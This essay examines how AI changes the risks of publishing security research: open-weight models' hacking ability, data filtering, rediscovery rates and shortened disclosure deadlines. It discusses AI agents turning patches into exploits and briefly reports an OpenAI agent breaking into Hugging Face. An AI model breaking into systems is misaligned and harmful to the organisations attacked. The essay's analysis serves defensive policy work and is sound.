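Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend what open models can do in cyberattacks. By its own test it succeeded, because the released version doesn't beat DeepSeek's model, as the unfiltered one would have. But an attacker who can choose between the two will choose DeepSeek's, so the filtering lowered the score available to that attacker by at most 4.8 points, the difference between 90.5 and 85.7 percent. Two months earlier, Z.ai had done the opposite and trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. One company's restraint therefore achieves little unless the makers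 of comparable models also hold back.

Filtering affects anyone who uses the model as released, whatever their skill, but people who know how to train models can train some of the filtered material back in. Chen and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on public exploits and improved its exploit quality score by more than 42.5 percent. Nobody ran the exploits it wrote. Such a small model also has more room to improve than Kimi, so the gain might be smaller for Kimi.

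Someone without that skill can give the model a published advisory or paper to read. The notes in the processor experiment helped models in much the same way. Filtering can limit what a model learns about attacks in training, but users can still supply that information as long as the research stays public.

### How much came from security literature?

The unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points more than its predecessor, and the filtered version scored 47.7 points more. So 83 percent of the gain remained when the attack material was removed, which suggests that most of the gain came from general skill. That is plausible, because writing an exploit, like debugging, involves reading unfamiliar code, running it, working out why it failed and trying again.

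The share of the improvement that survived filtering depends on the scale, however. Filtering lowered the success rate from 90.5 to 81 percent, but it also doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, which looks like a bigger loss. On a logarithmic scale of the odds of success, which accounts for scores being capped at 100 percent, 73 percent of the improvement survived.

A more serious problem is that the filtered model had probably been trained on a lot of security literature despite the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, covering hundreds of kinds of tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in this later training. If Moonshot filtered only the later training, the released model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks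 from its original training text. The 81 percent would then be the score of a model that was trained on text about attacks but trained less on carrying them out. A model never trained on such text might score much lower.

However, Kimi K3 was presumably trained on the same background literature and solved only a third of the tasks. Training on the literature was clearly not enough, and the later training more than doubled the score even without the attack material.

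The comparison also covers only one pair of training runs and one test. The gap between another pair might be several points larger or smaller, and other attacks may depend more on specialised knowledge, as the processor attacks did. Moonshot's filter removed practice tasks as well as text, so even a perfect measurement of the drop in performance wouldn't show how much of it came from removing research papers.

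To separate these effects, researchers could train several models from scratch with the same amount of compute, some with security writing in their training data and some without, then test each with and without the relevant paper in the prompt. Training models as large as Kimi this way would be extremely expensive. Smaller models would be affordable, but they might rely more on memorised examples than large ones do.

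### How long a head start lasts

Restricting access to a closed model protects people only until an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also measure hacking ability, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of ability.

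| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on three new simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

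Raschka's figure grew by a month because the lag increases every day until a better open model appears. His figure is shorter than the others. The difference may be partly due to Moonshot's filtering, though GLM-5.3 had no such filtering and trails by 6 to 7 months on hacking. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, and developers may have had equally good models privately for some time before then.

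Less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described how GLM-5.3 had done this with published Firefox fixes for about $1,000 of computing. Open models are also often cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and would have paid $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at list prices.

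The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of AISI's new simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Claude Mythos 5, and refused nothing (AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Neither model finished the hardest network, Zero Energy, but the closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). Limiting access to those two models could therefore still keep a valuable capability from attackers.

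A model half a year behind the best models may be good enough for many criminals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that agents criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once.

Government rules could lengthen the lag. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of automated tools for finding flaws, according to InternetUA. If the rules covered downloadable models, attackers outside China might have to rely on American ones. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind on Raschka's general index in December. People would keep using models they had already downloaded.

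Whether a head start of four to seven months is enough depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Firefox and Windows users can get a finished fix within days or weeks, which leaves most of that time for finding flaws and writing fixes. Shehada and Qian found that fixes can take six months or more to reach Android phones, so that delay alone could use up the whole head start.

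## Does AI make publishing attack research more dangerous?

The argument that AI makes publishing attack research more dangerous has three premises: a published attack tells attackers something they would not soon learn otherwise, AI lets more of them use it, and defenders benefit less than attackers from the same text or benefit too late. If one of these is false for a particular paper, AI may still make attackers more dangerous, but it doesn't make publishing that paper much more dangerous.

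People were arguing about attackers' knowledge and defenders' delays long before language models, and their theories help to show what AI changes.

### When secrecy works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster's "loose lips sink ships."

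| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

A detailed advisory for the document server would fall under information sharing, because both sides can use it.

Secrecy protects best against a first attack. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next one walks around it, and somebody may post its location online. Attackers try popular software over and over with little effort, so its hidden weaknesses tend not to stay hidden. AI makes each attempt easier, so by this reasoning it further weakens the protection that secrecy gives.

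But the open-source view also assumes that disclosure tells attackers little they don't already know. AI weakens that assumption because it may help attackers use facts they have had access to for years but couldn't act on. The blog Shostack + Friends objected at the time that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that a defender who expects them to need weeks may make bad decisions. Defenders can more easily misjudge this when attackers' tools improve every few months.

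### Rescorla's inequality

The security engineer Eric Rescorla asked whether looking for flaws does any good at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who has just found a flaw and can report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into machines that nobody has updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with probability p_r. That attacker uses it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until the secret gets out and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure then reduces the expected cost only if:

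p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret and public attacks do equal damage, disclosure does more good than harm when the chance of rediscovery is above 50 percent. If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, the chance has to be above 91 percent.

Rescorla found only weak evidence that researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, which would make the remaining ones likely to be found again. Even when he ignored biases that exaggerated the decline, half the flaws took about two and a half years to be found, and the data were also consistent with an endless supply. He added that harm counts for less if it comes later. In his model, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, keeping a flaw secret is better than disclosing it even if attackers are certain to find it eventually, unless secret exploitation adds more than about 12 percent to the cost.

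Critics thought Rescorla had underestimated rediscovery, in which different people find the same flaw independently. One wrote on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied there that the question was open and needed more study. In a dissertation on measuring software security, Ozment reported a falling rate of new flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its audits, and strong anecdotal evidence of rediscovery.

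AI could make disclosure easier or harder to justify under Rescorla's inequality. The inequality favours disclosure when p_r, the probability that someone else will rediscover the vulnerability, exceeds C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub). Here C_priv is the harm from attacks if someone finds the vulnerability and exploits it privately, and C_pub is the harm from attacks after public disclosure. If both are 10, the threshold is 50 percent. If faster exploits double C_pub, the threshold rises to 67 percent, and if automatic updates halve C_pub, it falls to 33 percent. Rescorla anticipated both effects. AI should also raise p_r, which favours disclosure.

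His argument covers only the routine publication of new flaws of known kinds. He thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile, so the inequality applies better to an advisory than to a conference paper on a new attack technique.

### Why software was the easy case

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why publication often helps defenders more in software than in other fields. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

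Other fields lack some of these advantages. Research on making a virus helps defenders little if nobody can develop a vaccine, and instructions for enriching uranium don't help anyone protect against a nuclear weapon. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

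Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to copy the disclosure habits of computer security without checking that the same conditions held. Computer security researchers now have to check whether those conditions hold in their own field, because some of their research concerns flaws that a patch can't remove.

### What disclosure did to attacks before AI

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) studied attacks on real computers using Symantec antivirus records of about 300 million files downloaded on 11 million machines. They started from known flaws in Windows software, identified the malware that exploited them, and looked up when each malicious file had first appeared.

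"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, but for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines studied. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malware variants appeared each day, and the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

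In Rescorla's terms, C_pub looked much larger than C_priv, at least by number of machines, though the victims attacked while the flaws were still secret may have been more valuable. Variants are also a poor measure of damage, since criminals can repackage one exploit many times. The study has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Publicity, a fix and a public description often arrive together, so the rise can't be attributed to the description alone.

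*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) comes closer to isolating the effect of how researchers disclose flaws, because it compares attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was the same. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to disclose in full, so differences between the flaws could explain part of this result.

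Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported more flaws overall, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. Google counted roughly twice as many disclosures in August 2026 as in January. If the old pattern still holds, publishing detailed research does more harm in a year like this, even if attackers don't use AI.

### Would attackers have found it anyway?

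Early estimates of rediscovery varied widely. CyberScoop reported that RAND studied a private stockpile of zero-days and found that outsiders had discovered 5.7 percent of them after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset was small and possibly unusual. People who stockpile exploits presumably prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of 12.7 percent across its dataset, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. In those two products, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

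By 2026, several projects said they were getting many more duplicate bug reports. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day. He said that most were correct, and that duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. The kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, describes several researchers using AI to find the same bugs at once, "often on the same day".

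The mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* has similar accounts. The Linux maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people reported maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once.

If Bagnall's estimate is right and a third of Samba flaws are reported more than once, a person who reports a valid flaw has at least an even chance that somebody else has reported it too, or will. For example, if one of three flaws is reported twice and the others once each, two of the four reports concern the same flaw.

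Duplicate reports are common partly because many people put the same questions to the same few models. Another participant in the thread concluded that everyone should treat a flaw found with AI as already public. Duplicate reports also occur outside open source. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get expensive goods for free. Ten other people had already reported it within six weeks.

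This changes Rescorla's calculation. If another researcher will report the flaw in a month anyway, staying silent only postpones the public attacks by a month. At a discount rate of 12 percent a year, that delay reduces their cost by about 1 percent, and even a small chance that an attacker finds the flaw first would outweigh that saving.

However, all these duplicates came from people who report flaws. Attackers probably find the same flaws, since they can use the same models, but there is little direct evidence of it. Attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of AI-discovered flaws by mid-2026. *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. There would probably be more known attacks if attackers were regularly finding these flaws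 first and using them widely, though secret attacks can go unnoticed for a long time, as the Symantec data showed.

The chance that someone else will find the same flaw is also a stronger reason to report and fix it quickly than to publish a detailed description. In Rescorla's model, the report, the fix and the description are a single event, but a finder can give the vendor all the details while publishing far fewer of them.

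Duplicate reports are also weak evidence about original research. Most of the flaws they describe come from familiar programming mistakes, which models are good at spotting. A paper that introduces a new way to extract secrets from a processor contains an idea that few people might have had. The premise that publication gives attackers new information is therefore weak for ordinary software flaws and much stronger for new techniques.

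Researchers sometimes argue that a paper does no harm because a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because if every group thinks that way, they all publish. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

### Who can use the text once it is public?

Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the danger to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of research but not to discover it themselves. AI widens this zone by letting less skilled people apply a finding, and narrows it by letting more people make the discovery without the paper. Whether publication becomes more dangerous depends on which effect is larger.

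In the two-by-two comparison used earlier, publishing helps attackers most when they have the moderate model, and much less when they have no AI or the strong model. The early experiments resemble the moderate case, since GPT-4 could exploit most of the known flaws with a description and almost none without one. By November 2026, a patch still helped GPT-5.6, but a written description gave it no clear benefit.

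None of these studies measured the effect of publication without AI, so they can't show how much AI changed it. For a beginner trying to exploit a memory error, though, the effect without AI must have been close to zero, because no advisory would have got them to a working exploit. Specialists could already turn an important patch into an exploit within a day or so, which leaves AI less room to raise their success rate. The largest increase is probably among people in between, who can run software and set up a test machine but have never written an exploit.

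The danger also depends on what researchers publish. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, released code helps the least capable attackers most, while a scientific insight helps those who could almost have found it themselves. An agent that can write the code from the insight helps less capable attackers use the insight too, so withholding the code protects less than it did. But the agents in *RECLAIM* still succeeded far more often when researchers had released their code.

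The premise that AI lets more people use published attack research is well supported, but attackers will no longer need the publication once a model can find the flaw unaided. They will then be more successful than ever, and researchers will have little influence over that by withholding their work.

### How quickly a fix reaches users

Defenders benefit from a publication when it leads them to do something in time. How soon that happens depends on the type of flaw.

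| What the research is about | How defenders respond | How AI changes the risk of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and software that updates itself | Fix within hours to weeks | Little after the update, more just before it |
| Phones, routers and other slow devices | Fix after months, or never | A lot |
| Processors and other hardware | Partial workarounds, then new hardware over years | A lot, and for longer |
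| Cryptographic standards | Withdrawal before adoption, slow replacement afterwards | Little before adoption, a lot afterwards |
| General attack techniques | Better design and separate fixes for each product | Varies with how new the idea is |

**Quickly updated software.** When a shop fixes a flaw on its own website, every customer is protected at once, so a detailed account published the next day gives attackers nothing to use against the site. Attackers have days or weeks to build an exploit for a browser flaw, but they can work from the fix itself, so leaving out the explanation does little to stop them. How people install software can matter more than the software itself. Bagnall has colleagues who seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, while their own workstations update other programs automatically. He suggests that such different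 projects may need different security processes.

Android phones can stay vulnerable for months after a fix is public. If a detailed write-up is published during that time, attackers have months to use it, while most owners have no fix to install. The write-up does help the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could have received it privately.

**Hardware.** A flaw in a chip can outlast several generations of AI models, so the models available when a paper is published are a poor guide to its risk. Adapting Spectre to another chip required an expert in 2018, but by 2026 a specialised AI system could do most of the work. Nobody can withdraw a published paper when a better model comes out, so a researcher writing about hardware has to consider what attackers could do with the paper five or ten years later. Later models hardly matter for a browser flaw, because it will be fixed before they arrive.

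Publishing the AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed cryptographic signature standard, endangered almost nobody because nobody had deployed it. Open scrutiny works best before a standard is adopted, which is why designers invite it then. After adoption, replacing an algorithm means changing software, devices and stored keys worldwide. Replacing an encryption algorithm also won't protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

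**General techniques.** When a paper describes a general technique such as path traversal, there is no single vendor to warn, because the technique applies to the document server and to thousands of other products, including some that nobody maintains. Models can help both attackers and maintainers search for these products, and a programming framework that rejects dangerous file names can protect many of them at once. The first paper on such a technique is very useful to defenders, because they can't design against something they have never heard of, but a twentieth paper that adds a faster way to exploit it helps them much less.

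The premise that defenders gain too little or too late is therefore false for much ordinary software but true for many devices and chips. The three premises are most likely to all hold for a new technique against hardware or devices that are slow to get patches, especially if the researchers release working code.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more from AI?

Defenders of openness can accept that attackers now read faster and still think publishing is right. In Swire's account, disclosure helps most when there are many users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when no authority can order them all to install a fix. This largely fits the schools and companies that run PaperCut servers, and AI changes none of it. A secret advisory would have kept the owners ignorant, while an attacker could still have compared the patched and unpatched versions. AI may strengthen the case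 for openness, since the owner of the document server can ask a model to explain the advisory, check the settings and search the logs. This argument is convincing where a patch already exposes the flaw, but less so where there is no patch or where the publication reveals much more than the patch does.

The opposing view is that agents currently favour attackers. An agent that can run an exploit, see it fail and try again can keep doing tedious work that used to make people give up, and some defences protect computers mainly by making attacks tedious. Happe and colleagues judge that attackers benefit more in the short term, largely because of costs. A model can produce a plausible but false vulnerability report in seconds, and a maintainer may need hours or days to check it. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the share of valid reports fell from a long-run 15 percent to 5 percent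 in 2025, and the project stopped paying rewards. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff used an open-weight model to investigate because their preferred model refused to help.

Anand's experience fits this view. With AI, he built an exploit for an already patched flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, in 30 minutes. Joos also reports that VulnCheck found the median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. But the median includes zero-days, so like the averages discussed earlier, it doesn't measure how fast people turn publications into exploits.

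Happe and colleagues also think that defensive AI could restore the balance between attackers and defenders in the long run. The curl project has since adopted AI tools itself, and its founder now spends hours a day on good reports. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and it credits Claude Mythos Preview with 271 of the fixes in a single release. Defenders such as Mozilla have an advantage over attackers because they can run a model on the whole program before release and remove the flaws it finds, so an attacker who later runs the same model will find fewer.

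In the meantime, every fix also gives attackers something new to study. Those 423 changes did so, and they made more work for anyone who builds products from Firefox's code and updates them slowly. Models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so Bagnall thinks it matters more that everyone gets the fix at the same time, at least if the concern is opportunistic attackers with little skill.

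Whether the balance shifts back depends partly on whether flaws run out, which Rescorla couldn't settle. A burst of fixes doesn't show that they do, because a new tool would produce one even if the supply of flaws were endless. If Mozilla keeps searching just as hard with better models and finds fewer flaws each month, defenders are probably getting ahead. If the number stays high, defenders will be publishing fixes at this rate for years, and people whose devices get updates slowly will bear most of the risk.

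## How are the rules for disclosing and publishing security research changing?

Most disclosure rules give the vendor time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. This protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The deadline exists because some vendors would otherwise put off the fix indefinitely. The usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that a vendor can write a fix in that time and that the flaw will stay secret that long.

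Open-source projects often need an embargo as well, an agreement among everyone who knows about a flaw to keep quiet until a set date. For example, many companies package the same Linux code, and an embargo lets them have their updates ready at the same time. This only works if everyone can keep the flaw secret while they work on it. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) describes how awkward that is for volunteers. They can't put the fix in the project's public code, run their usual automatic tests or ask other contributors for a review, and they have to remember who knows about which flaw. In his view, most embargoes leak because somebody forgot a step.

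Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, made the 90-day deadline popular. Its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. Otherwise it published on day 90, although a vendor who was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. For flaws already under attack, the deadline was 7 days. The 30-day wait began as a trial meant to give businesses time to install patches, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

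### The case against 90 days

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that this window no longer protects users. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions he considers false: that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, that anyone else will take a while to find it, that the vendor has a comfortable head start on the fix, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn the fix into an exploit.

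Some of his evidence comes from his own experience with the online shop flaw that ten others had already reported and with the React patch. His React exploit could only knock a site offline, though, which is usually easier than taking it over.

Anand also cites two Linux flaws from spring 2026. A security team used AI to find the first, Copy Fail, and published it in late April. A tiny script could give an attacker full control of nearly every Linux distribution going back to 2017. Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days. A week later, Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on a related flaw, Dirty Frag. Someone else published details within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

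These cases don't all support the same conclusion. Copy Fail mainly shows how fast attackers start using a finished exploit, which is a reason to hold back the script rather than to publish sooner. The Dirty Frag embargo failed, but the finder had already submitted patches in public, so whoever broke it may have worked from those patches instead of finding the flaw independently.

Anand's main demand is that vendors fix critical flaws immediately. He also wants researchers to push for shorter deadlines, which is harder to judge. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance per day of finding a particular flaw. They then have about a 60 percent chance of finding it within 90 days, and a 26 percent chance within 30. A 30-day deadline removes more than half of this risk if the vendor meets it. If the vendor still needs 90 days, the details are public for the last 60, and every attacker can use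 them. Anand kept the details of the shop flaw vague because the shop hadn't fixed it yet.

Embargoes can also fail when developers discuss a fix in public, because the discussion can reveal the flaw. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, discusses the probe that reached Madhavapeddy's server ten minutes after a fix was proposed. Willison concludes that current embargo practices look incompatible with discovery at that speed and that open-source projects need new processes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, agrees that a rumour is enough for an agent to find an exploit.

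Neither of them says what should replace embargoes. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having the networks that deliver web pages block attacks on sites that haven't updated. The first proposal is a stricter embargo, with all the drawbacks Bressers describes. The third looks more promising, because a few large networks could protect many sites.

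### What shorter deadlines cost

Maintainers have to fix more flaws in less time. The maintainer of rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage, told other developers that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign the project's CVE numbers in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. He therefore releases fixes before the flaws have numbers, so users who rely on CVE numbers to decide what to install may miss the fixes.

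Large vendors raised other objections when Project Zero consulted them. One was that engineers would fix the flaws with the strictest deadlines first, even if others were more severe. Another was that a vendor who couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. Both objections are somewhat self-serving, but the behaviour they describe is plausible, and if vendors stopped trying, users would be worse off than under a longer deadline that vendors take seriously.

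*Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a disclosure process based on people and trust. Fox writes for Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and benefits from hearing about flaws early. But customers of Linux distributors benefit too, and somebody has to check that a hurried fix works.

### Project Zero and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

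On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The wait is 90 days for now, and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The table applies each rule to two vendors from the old policy's examples, one that takes 47 days to release a fix and one that takes 83.

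| Rule | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30, until November 2026 | Details 30 days after the fix | Details 30 days after the fix |
| 90 days, now | 43 days after | 7 days after |
| 60 days, from February 2027 | 13 days after | 23 days before |
| 30 days, from January 2028 | 17 days before | 53 days before |

For a vendor that fixes flaws within 60 days, the current rule is more generous than the old one. The pressure falls on slow vendors at first and reaches almost all vendors in 2028. Project Zero had previously run a trial of publishing after 90 days in every case, partly to encourage more thorough patches, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

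Silvanovich argues for dropping the extra days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of security. She calls the assumption that exploits follow patches with no delay a reasonable but imperfect model. It fits simple flaws like PaperCut's but is too pessimistic for memory errors. Claude Mythos Preview turned fewer than half of the patches in Anthropic's tests into exploits, and almost nobody managed to use the PHP2Shell flaws in the first week after the fix. In such cases, withholding details for a month may still protect some people.

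Project Zero also chose a fixed date because of its workload. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. A fixed date avoids that negotiation and is easy to automate. The team doesn't adjust the date for severity, because it believes attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. It still makes exceptions for flaws that are already public or being exploited, and says it will continue to make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre.

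Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will still wait after a patch before publishing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. Both organisations think independent rediscovery is now common, but they disagree about whether withholding details after a patch is useful.

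Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch with its reports where possible, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large batch. It also says that it had not published some serious flaws when its existing 90-day deadline passed, and that it gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline that Anthropic doesn't enforce puts little pressure on maintainers, and a shorter one may be harder to enforce.

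Project Zero has also started announcing that a flaw exists before anyone has fixed it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor, the product and the report date about a week after reporting a flaw. The aim is to alert companies that build products on other companies' components, because they often take a long time to pass on existing fixes. Willis expected the notices not to help attackers because they contain no technical details, but Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings.

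A year later, the claim that a rumour of a flaw is enough to find it makes the trial look riskier. But Madhavapeddy's agents knew roughly what the flaw was about, and these notices don't include even that. Attackers presumably search popular products anyway, so they may learn little from the notices except that there is a flaw to find.

### Open-source projects give up some embargoes

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed that a security bug found by AI should count as public. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the reporting guide, replied that this would help the security team a lot, but he had reservations (Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*). The kernel adopted a version of the rule that month because several researchers so often found the same bug at once (Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*).

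Under the more precise November revision, the fix and a description go through the normal public process, while the full report and the code that triggers the bug go privately to the maintainers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). The private security list is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. Maintainers can doubt a report if its triggering code doesn't work, which should help them filter out plausible reports of bugs that don't exist.

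The guide overstates its case when it says that keeping AI-found bugs private "would protect nobody", because it also keeps the triggering code private, which makes sense only if secrecy protects somebody. An attacker can cheaply screen public fixes with a model, but without that code must still work out how to trigger the bug. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this for only a quarter of Shehada and Qian's candidates. The embargo mattered little for owners of Android phones in any case, because it lasted only a few days and they wait much longer than that for the fix.

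Other projects are moving the same way. The curl project now wants low- and medium-severity flaws reported in its public bug tracker. Bressers urges other projects to consider doing the same, though he admits that his predictions about the effects are speculation. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, names three more projects that seem to have given up on such embargoes, all makers of the servers that translate website names into addresses. Sorting by severity is risky because people sometimes misjudge how dangerous a flaw is, as Microsoft apparently did with one of the Windows flaws in Anthropic's tests.

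Handling security bugs in public works better when updates arrive quickly. Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates in September, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Mozilla has also planned more frequent releases.

### What governments have changed

CISA's recent directive BOD 26-04, which concerns defenders more than researchers, tells US agencies to prioritise updates by actual risk instead of general severity ratings. Bressers welcomes this but expects many companies' audit rules to take years to catch up, so volunteers will keep getting demands to fix harmless flaws immediately.

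Governments have struggled to restrict attack tools without also restricting research. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to their list of controlled exports. Happe and colleagues say researchers and companies objected because the rule interfered with sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a researcher who releases an attack agent as open source may lose that exemption. Happe and colleagues want future export rules to define the controlled tools narrowly and exempt research explicitly.

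### Papers about attack agents

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for research on attack agents. Someone who finds the flaw in the document server can tell its maker, but someone who builds an agent that can attack thousands of products has nobody in particular to tell. The agent also becomes more dangerous when a user connects it to a newer model, even if its author does no further work.

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, a survey by Happe and Cito (2025, revised 2026), examines how researchers handle this in 54 papers that present such agents. Of these papers, 57 percent recognised that both attackers and defenders could use the work, and 44 percent mentioned both harms and benefits. Only four papers (7 percent) explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead.

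Researchers released the code of 21 agents (39 percent), and another six papers included the attack prompts without the full code. In four papers, researchers said they were withholding the code or limiting access for security reasons. The other 23 didn't mention availability, so it's impossible to know whether caution was a factor. Awareness of the danger evidently didn't stop people from publishing, since 70 percent of the papers that released code or prompts recognised dual use, compared with 44 percent of the others.

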